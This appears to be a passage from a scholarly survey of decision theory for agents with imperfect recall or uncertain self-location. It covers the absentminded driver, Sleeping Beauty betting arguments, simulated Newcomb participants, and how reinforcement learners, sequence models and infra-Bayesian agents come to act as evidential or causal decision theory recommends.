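In the absentminded driver problem, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, the number of times the agent chooses depends on her own choices rather than on a coin, as it does in Sleeping Beauty. A driver must take the second exit from a motorway to get home, which is worth 4 to her. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if she misses both she has to stay at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at the second she will not remember passing the first. She can choose at random, with any probability of exiting.

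Let b be the probability that she continues at any exit she reaches. Before she sets off, the plan is worth

U(b) = (1 − b) × 0 + b × (1 − b) × 4 + b × b × 1 = 4b − 3b²

This is highest at b = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth only 1, and always leaving is worth nothing.

On reaching an exit, she has to consider which one it is. If she expects to continue with probability 2/3, she reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so a thirder gives the first exit a credence of 3/5 and the second 2/5. A causal thirder then holds fixed what she would do at the other exit and compares her options:

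U(continue) = 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

U(leave) = 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Leaving and continuing are tied, so she has no reason to depart from the plan. If she expected to continue more often than the plan specifies, leaving would look better, and if she expected to continue less often, continuing would look better. As in Death in Damascus, only one set of expectations is stable, and here it matches the best plan. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry proposed this solution in 1997.

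Piccione and Rubinstein had reached a more troubling result. They kept the credence in the first exit at 3/5 but assumed that if the driver changed her coin now, she would change it at both exits. With the best coin, she then continues with probability only 1/3, so she seems to have a reason to abandon her plan at the first exit she sees, although she always knew she would reach one. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* considers this conflict only apparent. One flaw in the calculation is that it keeps the credence fixed, even though a driver who continues less often is less likely to be at the second exit.

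Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, compares how halfers and thirders would handle the case under each decision theory.

| Pairing | Probability of continuing | What she expects at an exit |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with halving | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.53 | 1.67 |
| CDT with thirding | 2/3 is stable, but every coin then looks equally good | 1.60 |
| CDT with halving | Nothing is stable if she holds her other choice fixed | – |

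For an evidential halfer, nothing changes on the road. Her credence that the first toss tells her to continue equals the coin's bias, so every coin has the same value at an exit as it had at home. An evidential thirder values a coin at

(8b − 6b²) / (1 + b)

The numerator is twice the value of the plan, because she counts each trip past the first exit twice, once at each exit. The denominator is the average number of exits she reaches. The coin she prefers would have been worth 1.28 at the start, less than the 1.33 she could have had.

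Causal halving is the difficult case because it can leave the driver without a stable choice. Schwarz first assumes that she holds fixed her credence c that she continues at an exit. If c is below about 0.743, continuing for certain looks best, and if it is above, leaving does. At 0.743 the two options tie at about 1.49, but tossing a coin with that bias is worth only about 1.32, so she prefers either option to the toss. In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz remarks that on one interpretation of the driver's problem the instability remains even when she may randomise. He tentatively suggests that she should not hold c fixed, because it concerns exits that include the one she is at, and her present choice therefore affects it. CDT would then also recommend continuing with probability 2/3.

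In later work Schwarz concluded that all four pairings have different solutions. Causal thirders and evidential halfers can both end up continuing with probability 2/3, but only the evidential halfer prefers the coin with that probability. The causal thirder is indifferent between it and the other coins, which Schwarz thinks counts against her solution. She is indifferent only if she is sure that she will use the 2/3 coin, and it is hard to see how she could be sure of that if she is indifferent at every exit.

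### Rooms of different colours

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer's Dutch book uses a case in which her information differs between wakings. Here the researchers always wake Beauty on both days, and on Tuesday she again has no memory of Monday, but the colour of the room varies. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

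When Beauty wakes in a white room, there are three possibilities: it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's was black. She should give each a credence of 1/3. Halfers and thirders agree about this, because she wakes twice however the coins land and sees white exactly once in each of the three cases. Her credence that the second coin landed "opposite" is therefore 2/3.

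Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers a bet that costs 20 and returns 42 if the second coin lands grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another bet that costs 24 and returns 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

| Second coin | Sunday's bet | Bets in white or black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |

Everyone accepts the bet on Sunday, which is worth 1 on average. In a white room, a causal agent refuses the other bet, because its expected return is 2/3 × 33 = 22 and it costs 24. An evidential agent reasons that if she buys here she also buys in the black room, if there is one:

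2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

She buys, and by the same reasoning she buys in the black room too. She loses 2 for certain, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

Conitzer attributes her mistake to a biased sample of black rooms. Buying in a black room loses money only if the other room is grey, and she can rule that case out when she sees white. She therefore counts only the black-room purchases that gain money. In the original problem, halving offsets the evidential agent's habit of counting similar choices together. Here her credences contain no error to offset that habit.

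The argument requires Beauty's choice in one room to be evidence about her choice in another where she has different but symmetric information. An evidential theorist could deny this and hold that a choice is evidence only about wakings she can't tell apart from the present one. Conitzer finds that unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we should expect her to be kind to people on her right as well, unless we know of a relevant difference between the sides. An examination of Beauty's brain might also have shown that room colour has no influence on how she decides. The link need not be very strong, because with these stakes EDT favours buying if buying now raises her credence that she buys in the other coloured room by more than a third.

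The bookmaker uses no information that Beauty lacks. He can sleep and forget along with her, and can tell her his whole strategy in advance. Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces the white and black wakings with two women who think alike and share a bank account, and they lose money in the same way. He admits that a Dutch book against two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than one against a single person. He also allows that evidential theorists might keep their theory for brain lesions and predictors while abandoning it for choices like one's own, though it isn't clear how they could separate the two kinds of case.

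An updateless evidential agent avoids the loss because she compares rules before she sees any colour, and she can see then that always buying in white and black rooms loses 3 on average. An evidential agent therefore takes the loss only if she updates on the colour and then treats her choice as evidence about rooms of another colour.

### Matching the best plan

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) identifies a general reason why causal thirders do well in all these bets. He calls a game additive if what Beauty does at one waking doesn't affect her later wakings or information, or how much her other acts earn. In every additive game, a causal thirder follows a plan that is best ex ante.

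The proof rearranges the sum that gives a plan's value. Each term in the sum is the chance that a possible waking occurs times what the agent's act earns there. When a thirder wakes, her credence in each waking she might be at is proportional to its chance of occurring, so the act that looks best to her is the one that adds most to the plan's value. A causal halfer splits her credence in tails between two wakings, so she gives each tails waking too little weight.

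CDT can fail in non-additive games whatever credences the agent has. In Conitzer's "Three Awakenings", researchers wake Beauty three times, and she presses Left or Right each time without remembering the other days. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice, and $100 if three times. Nobody disputes her credences, because no coin is tossed and each day is equally likely.

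Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button on the other two days. Pressing Right now raises her winnings from $200 to $300 if that button is Left, and from nothing to $100 if it is Right. CDT therefore recommends Right, and pressing Right every day earns her $100. EDT recommends Left, and pressing Left every day earns her $200. Conitzer concludes that earnings are in general a poor guide to which credences are correct. He describes a variant in which a Beauty with absurdly wrong credences earns more than one who understands the game.

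Her certainty that the other two choices match contributes to this result. If she can press Right with an independent probability p each day, the plan is worth

200 + 300p − 1,200p² + 800p³

dollars, which is highest, at about $221, when p is 0.146. A causal agent who expects to follow this plan on the other days is indifferent about what she does today, just as the driver was. But always pressing Right is also stable, since a single change to Left would leave her with nothing.

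*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), which Oesterheld and Conitzer wrote with two colleagues, turns these ideas into two tests of a plan. A plan passes the causal test, which uses a general form of thirding, if the agent would not expect to do better by changing her act at any one waking while following the plan at all the others. It passes the evidential test, which uses a general form of double halving, if she would not expect to do better by changing her act at all the wakings she can't tell apart.

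A plan that is best ex ante passes both tests. Under the other two pairings it can fail. At a ticket price of 0.75, an evidential thirder would depart from the plan by buying, and at 0.6 a causal halfer would depart from it by refusing. But a plan can pass a test without being best. Always pressing Right passes the causal test, though not the evidential one. A plan that is not best can also pass the evidential test if the two rooms have different colours. Suppose Beauty earns 2 for pressing Left in both rooms, 1 for pressing Right in both and nothing otherwise. Always pressing Right then passes the evidential test, because changing her choice in one room alone would leave her with nothing. This test treats a choice in one room as no evidence about a room that looks different, a restriction that Conitzer considers unreasonable as an account of evidence.

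One can also question whether an agent who has woken up should still care about the plan. Conitzer concedes that a determined halfer may say no and instead maximise her expected payoff given her present beliefs. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that the ex ante standard suits artificial agents and teams, which should judge an act by its effect on the value of the whole game. For a person, the answer depends partly on how much she cares about her other wakings. Conitzer imagines a Beauty who cares only about chocolate she receives on the spot. Her choices would reflect her beliefs about where she is now, but he doubts that such a case could teach us more than the original problem.

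### Linked decisions

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017) gives a central role to the agents' concern for one another and does not use probabilities of being at a particular waking. Sleeping Beauty's actions cannot reveal such probabilities, because halfers who use evidential decision theory and thirders who use causal decision theory generally act alike. Long-run frequencies do not settle them either, because thirders count how often Beauty is right per waking and halfers count per experiment. Armstrong uses only what all sides accept: the chance of heads, what the agents want, the fact that they are identical, and ordinary decision theory for ordinary cases.

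His method can be illustrated with tickets in a version of Incubator where heads creates one person and tails creates two identical ones. Each can pay c for a ticket worth 1 on tails. Because they are identical, they all buy or all refuse, so we compare those two joint decisions. If they care about everyone's total welfare, buying is worth

0.5 × 2(1 − c) − 0.5 × c

and they should pay up to 2/3. If they care about average welfare, the second ticket adds nothing to the average, so buying is worth

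0.5 × (1 − c) − 0.5 × c

and they should pay only up to 1/2. The first group bets like causal thirders and the second like causal halfers, although they differ only in their values. Armstrong adds that selfishness is not clearly defined when there are copies, and that two ways of defining it lead to different decisions. The Dutch book arguments, in his view, also assume without saying so how much the copies value one another.

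He supports such joint decisions with principles about consistency. An agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her later self will forget the commitment or want something else. So Beauty can decide on Sunday what she will do at both wakings, but on Monday she can't commit herself to a decision on Tuesday, because she will forget it. Agents who face the same choices, with the same probabilities and consequences, should also decide the same way, however their situations arose. The decision Beauty would make on Sunday therefore extends to people whom a machine has just created, who had no earlier chance to commit themselves.

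For agents who are not identical, Armstrong also relies on "self-confirming linkings". These are beliefs about how one's own decision relates to the other agents' decisions, and they are true if the agents hold them. He describes the resulting theory as the anthropic version of FDT and of updateless decision theory.

A causal theorist will object that buying a ticket doesn't make anyone else buy one, so linking the decisions counts benefits that the act does not produce. Armstrong defends the theory on practical grounds: agents who decide this way can secure certain gains. He does not claim that it is the ideal theory. It also leaves the original puzzle unsolved, because Beauty can wonder how the coin landed even when nobody is offering her a bet.

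### A participant who may be a simulation

Not knowing which copy one is can change CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem itself. Neal thinks a predictor could be right nearly every time only by simulating a participant's thoughts in detail. It would measure her brain, run her deliberation on a computer and fill the opaque box according to what the simulated participant decides. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On that view the simulated participant is conscious, and someone deliberating in front of the boxes cannot tell whether she is the person or the simulation.

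If she is the person, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put the million in the real participant's box. With a credence of one half in each, and equal concern for the real participant in both cases,

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, regardless of the predictor's accuracy. Halving and thirding agree here, because both participants exist however the decision turns out. Even a credence of 0.001 in being the simulation would be enough for CDT to recommend one box.

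EDT also recommends one box, by a margin of $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy. With a nearly perfect predictor this is about twice the causal figure, because EDT counts the other participant's choice as well as the decision-maker's own. Neal does not think the case helps to decide between the theories. He uses it to weaken the intuition for one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor, since CDT can accommodate that intuition. Lewis had called a replica the best predictive process, but Neal observes that Lewis did not consider that the person deliberating might be the replica.

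Neal raises several objections himself:

- The simulated participant may not care what the real one wins, since her own existence is about to end. CDT then recommends both boxes, because her choice matters to her only if she is the person. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to the real participant's and who is never sure that she is the simulation.
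- The standard problem stipulates that the predictor has already filled the boxes, and this participant cannot be sure of that. Neal accepts that one might exclude the case for this reason, but he then denies that a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is possible.
- A simulation might not be conscious. Anyone who is conscious would then know that she is the person, and Neal would advise her to take both boxes.
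- Quantum physics forbids an exact copy of a person's physical state. A close simulation might still be possible, but Neal expects that for some people it would often choose differently.

The causal argument also depends on how many simulations the predictor runs. In another of Neal's examples, the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. A participant who is sure that the other three will take one box has no reason to do the same. If she is a simulation, the other two simulations already form a majority, and if she is the person, she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes.

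Neal calculates that the participants do best if each takes one box with a probability of about 0.99983. At that probability, a causal agent is indifferent between taking one box and taking both. Her credence that she is a simulation is 3/4, and the chance that the other two simulations split, so that her choice decides the prediction, is about 1 in 3,000. Taking one box therefore gains her $250 on average because she may decide the prediction, and loses her $250 on average because she may be the real person. The randomised plan is worth only about eight cents more than always taking one box. But Neal thinks it refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must always choose alike, because the plan works only if their choices can differ.

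## How an agent could learn the effects of its own choices

In the problems so far, the agent already knows how accurate the predictor is or how often smokers get cancer. An agent that has to learn such probabilities needs different data depending on which decision theory it uses. The data can also determine how an agent acts, because one that repeats whatever has had the best results may end up acting as EDT or CDT recommends without having considered either theory.

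### Records and trials

MacDermott and colleagues point out that an EDT agent needs records of similar agents, a CDT agent needs a trial that assigns acts in a way no predictor foresees, and an updateless CDT agent needs a trial that assigns policies.

Suppose a researcher collects each kind of data on Newcomb's problem in a population where half the people take one box and the predictor is right 90 percent of the time.

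| What the researcher does | One-boxers who find the million | Two-boxers who find the million | Act with the higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records what people choose for themselves | 90% | 10% | One box |
| Assigns acts at random after the prediction | 50% | 50% | Both boxes |
| Assigns policies at random before the prediction | 90% | 10% | One box |

The last row is for a predictor that examines people after they have adopted the assigned policy and detects that policy nine times in ten. Neal's predictor could not do this.

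Records of other agents' choices are useful to EDT only if those agents were similar to the one now deciding. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where doctors give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else. With one choice of figures, none of the patients on the first treatment recover, and 37.5 percent of those on the second do. Yet 40 percent would recover if everyone received the first treatment, compared with 30 percent if everyone received the second. The first treatment looks useless because the doctors give it only to patients whom neither treatment would help. Someone who must choose without knowing the patient's age is not in the doctors' position, so under EDT she need not go by their results.

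A trial of acts can also mislead when other people respond to the policy behind them. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving prevents enough accidents to make up for the slower journeys. The company then makes all its cars careful. Other drivers learn this and start cutting them off, which lengthens the journeys and removes some of the safety benefit. The trial correctly measured the effect of driving carefully for a day, but it didn't measure how other drivers would behave once they knew the cars were always careful, which the company needed to know.

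### Going against one's inclination

An agent can sometimes do better by combining records with a trial. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, show this with a dishonest casino that has two slot machines. The casino can predict which machine a gambler will choose from whether she is drunk and whether the machines are blinking, but gamblers don't know this. The machines can sense whether a gambler is drunk, and the casino sets the chances of winning for each of four equally common situations: drunk or sober, with the machines blinking or not.

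| Situation | Machine she is inclined to play | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, blinking | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Drunk, no blinking | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Drunk, blinking | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15 percent of the time on either machine. The law requires a win rate of 30 percent, which inspectors check by paying gamblers to play a machine chosen at random. These gamblers win 30 percent of the time on either machine, so the casino passes.

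Neither the survey nor the trial gives a gambler any reason to prefer one machine. But if she notices which machine she is about to play and then plays the other, she wins 45 percent of the time. She can work this out without knowing about the drink or the lights. Let q be the chance of winning on machine 2 for someone inclined to play machine 1. In the trial, half the people sent to machine 2 were inclined to play machine 1, and the other half were inclined to play machine 2 anyway and won at the survey's rate. So

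0.30 = 0.5 × q + 0.5 × 0.15

and q is 0.45. This calculation works only when there are two options. With more, the researcher would have to interrupt people as they are about to act, record what they intended, and then assign an act at random within each group.

The same hidden factors that set the payout also cause the gambler's intention, so she can learn something from it about her situation that she could not otherwise observe, even though the intention doesn't change the machine. As in the tickle defence, EDT and CDT agree once she has noticed her inclination, and both recommend the other machine.

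With a second set of payouts, machine 1 looks better in the survey and machine 2 looks better in the trial. People who choose their own machine win 40 percent of the time on machine 1 and 15 percent on machine 2, while people assigned a machine at random win 35 percent of the time on machine 1 and 37.5 percent on machine 2. People who go against their inclination again win 45 percent of the time, more than they would by always playing the same machine.

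In simulations of 1,000 plays at the first casino, a standard learning algorithm that ignored inclinations won about 150 fewer times than a player who knew everything. An algorithm that took the inclination into account won about 11 fewer times, and one that also started from the survey's figures won about 1 fewer. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, build a general decision criterion on this idea for agents with biases in hostile environments. Park and Lee extend it to systems in which an experimenter can send different versions of an input to different mechanisms. They caution that a counterfactual may be well defined mathematically even if no available experiment could measure it.

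The casino's machines respond to a gambler's condition, not her strategy. If many gamblers began reversing their choices, the casino could reset the payouts, and what the gamblers had learned would no longer hold.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

Bell and colleagues study learning in environments that respond to the learner's strategy. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour. A "value-based" learner estimates the reward that follows each act and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. In a "Newcomblike decision process", the rewards depend on both the act and the learner's policy, which here means the probabilities with which it chooses each act.

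In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box 10 or nothing. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is also full with probability p. The average rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

the policy as a whole: 5 + 5p

Always taking one box is the best policy and earns 10 a round. But whatever p is, the learner finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. It therefore takes both more and more often, and if its behavior converges, it earns 5 a round.

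Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner keeps trying every act, develops accurate estimates, and ends up choosing the act with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if all its acts are best given that policy. In their Newcomb problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable.

The learner comes to take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, without reasoning about causes. The predictor knows the learner's probabilities but not the result of each random choice, so the learner's occasional experiments work like a randomized trial. If the predictor instead forecast each act with 90 percent accuracy, one-boxing would earn 9 on average and two-boxing 6. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem, in which the same learner would come to take one box.

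A learner that stops experimenting may also keep taking one box, which is the better policy, because it never finds out that two-boxing would pay more.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus without a travel cost, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate can't do this, but one whose probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates can do better. In a lopsided version of the problem, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and such learners reliably found it if they reduced their random exploration slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-act problem in which learning drives even these learners away from the only ratifiable policy. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is ten times as large as a win, simulated learners kept switching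 between moves in longer and longer cycles.

Convergence does not guarantee a good result either. Suppose the learner plays against an opponent with the same policy, and each receives 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing B is ratifiable, so the learner can converge to it and receive 1 instead of 2.

A learner that assigns values to whole policies avoids the trap in Newcomb's problem, because it compares an average reward of 10 with an average reward of 5. Bell and colleagues report that earlier work usually found that such learners converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. If an overseer rewards each act according to its expected utility, the agent's behaviour can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own. Oesterheld (2019) works out which of the two theories describes the agent's behaviour in which situations.

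### Choosing more than once

An agent that already has a model of its environment can calculate what to do instead of experimenting. If it will make several choices, it must decide how much of its own future behaviour to treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways to extend EDT to sequences of choices. An "action-evidential" agent conditions only on the act it is about to perform. A "policy-evidential" agent also conditions on what it would do later, including in situations that may never arise. CDT has only one extension, because setting a future act provides no evidence about anything earlier.

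The two evidential agents choose differently in a longer version of the kitten story. Half of all agents have the parasite. Falling ill from it has a payoff of −10, and stroking a kitten has a payoff of 1. The agent can first pay a doctor 4 to remove any parasite. If it doesn't, it is certain to meet a kitten if healthy, but meets one with probability 0.2 if infected. Infected agents stroke the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with 0.2.

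Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, so for them the doctor is worth the fee if the risk of illness is above 0.4. The action-evidential agent gives a probability of 0.4 to falling ill without meeting a kitten and 0.6 to meeting one. If it meets one and refrains from stroking it, the risk of illness is only 1/21. The total is

0.4 + 0.6 × 1/21 = 0.43

and it pays the doctor. The policy-evidential agent counts its plan to refrain as evidence of health from the start. By its calculation the risk is 0.35, so it keeps its money. It has talked itself out of a check-up by planning not to touch a kitten it may never meet. The causal agent puts the risk at 0.5, sees the doctor, and would stroke any kitten it met.

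A policy-evidential agent is still not updateless. Suppose it may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is 99 percent accurate. A plan to look and then take one box whatever it sees is worth $990,000 by the agent's formula. But the agent considers only plans it would carry out, and it knows that after looking it would take both boxes. It therefore chooses not to look.

Everitt and colleagues also show that a causal agent needs more than a good record of acts and observations. Two models can give every sequence of acts and observations the same probability, even though one attributes a correlation to a hidden state, such as the parasite, and the other attributes it to chance. An evidential agent acts the same way on either model, but a causal agent may act differently because it holds the hidden state fixed when it considers an act. If the model contains only one possible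 hidden state, sequential CDT recommends the same acts as action-evidential theory. The modeller must decide what belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for doing so.

### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, learns the probability of each item in a sequence given the items before it. If the sequences record an expert's acts and observations, the model can imitate the expert by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can fail.

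In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so in the training data every opened box contains the prize. A model that doesn't know where the prize is can only pick a box at random. If it then conditions on having picked box 1, as though the expert had done so, it becomes certain that the prize is there. The correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion, and avoid it by treating the model's own acts as interventions:

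P(prize in box 1 | pick box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(pick box 1)) = 0.5

The error can outweigh later evidence. In another example, an expert plays a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitates the expert begins with a credence of 0.2 that arm 3 is best. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, only the loss counts, and its credence falls to

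(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.08

If it treats the pull as the expert's, its credence rises to

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33

The agent is more confident in arm 3 after losing, because it treats its own pull as six-to-one evidence for arm 3 and the loss as only three-to-one evidence against. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. In all three runs with interventions, the agent was mostly pulling the best arm by the end, while two of the three runs with conditioning settled on a wrong arm.

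The same thing can happen in conversation. People who write text usually have information that a language model lacks, such as what is on a menu. If the model guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers and then processes its own sentence as though an informed person had written it, it treats the guess as evidence that the restaurant serves them. The effect is small when the rest of the conversation reveals what the informed person would have known.

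Everitt and colleagues' sequential CDT treats the agent's next act as an intervention but conditions on acts the agent has already performed. In the one-step kitten problem, an agent that has stroked the kitten would raise its credence that it has the parasite from 0.5 to 0.8. Under Ortega and colleagues' rule, the credence would stay at 0.5. Conditioning suits the kitten problem because the parasite influences the agent's own behaviour, which makes the act a symptom. Ortega and colleagues' rule suits the prize problem, where the prize's location influenced only the expert and the imitator's random pick is unrelated to it.

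Self-delusion is therefore not an objection to EDT. An evidential agent with a correct model of how it chooses would know that its pick is independent of the prize, so conditioning on the pick would leave the probability at one half. The mistake is to assume that one's own choices follow the expert's pattern. It is also sometimes wrong to discard one's own acts as evidence. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, for example, need that evidence to predict others like themselves.

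Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that teaches a model the difference between observations and its own acts. For observations, the trainer scores the model's predictions against what actually happened. For acts, the model chooses for itself, and the trainer then scores it against what an expert would have done at that point. The method requires an expert to be present during training. Ortega and colleagues considered the problem open when only recordings are available, because a recording doesn't show what would have followed a different act. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) favours a compromise, in which the model first learns the structure of a task from plentiful recordings, and a little further training online then removes the delusion.

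### Infra-Bayesian learners

A more recent design, the "infra-Bayesian" agent, compares policies directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working version. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent does this only where it has grounds for the probabilities. Elsewhere it keeps a set of hypotheses without weights, judges each policy by its result under the hypothesis where that policy does worst, and picks the policy whose worst result is best.

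This kind of caution can lead to larger losses when traps are rare. In one test, agents chose between two arms, and in some simulated worlds the arm with the higher reward also carried a risk of losing 1,000. When 99 percent of worlds had this trap, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4 percent, compared with 65 percent for a Bayesian agent that initially thought traps very unlikely. A Bayesian agent with accurate expectations did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1 percent of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss relative to the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations.

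In their Newcomb problem, the transparent box contains 1 and the opaque box 10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's probability p of taking one box. If its accuracy is R, it fills the opaque box with probability

p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R)

The average reward is ten times this probability, plus 1 − p for the transparent box. It rises with p when 10 × (2R − 1) is greater than 1, or equivalently when R exceeds 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, earning the most possible each time.

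With these payoffs, EDT also recommends one box exactly when R exceeds 0.55, so the advantage Aryal and colleagues claim over classical decision theories holds only against CDT. The result doesn't depend on worst-case reasoning, since any agent that ranked policies by the same formula would choose the same policy.

The agent also learned nothing in this test, because its designers had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on its policy. To discover that dependence itself, it would have to try different policies, keeping each long enough to see how the predictor responded. Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could estimate expected reward as a function of its whole policy, which would in principle avoid the failures of value-based learning, but they leave open how practical this is.
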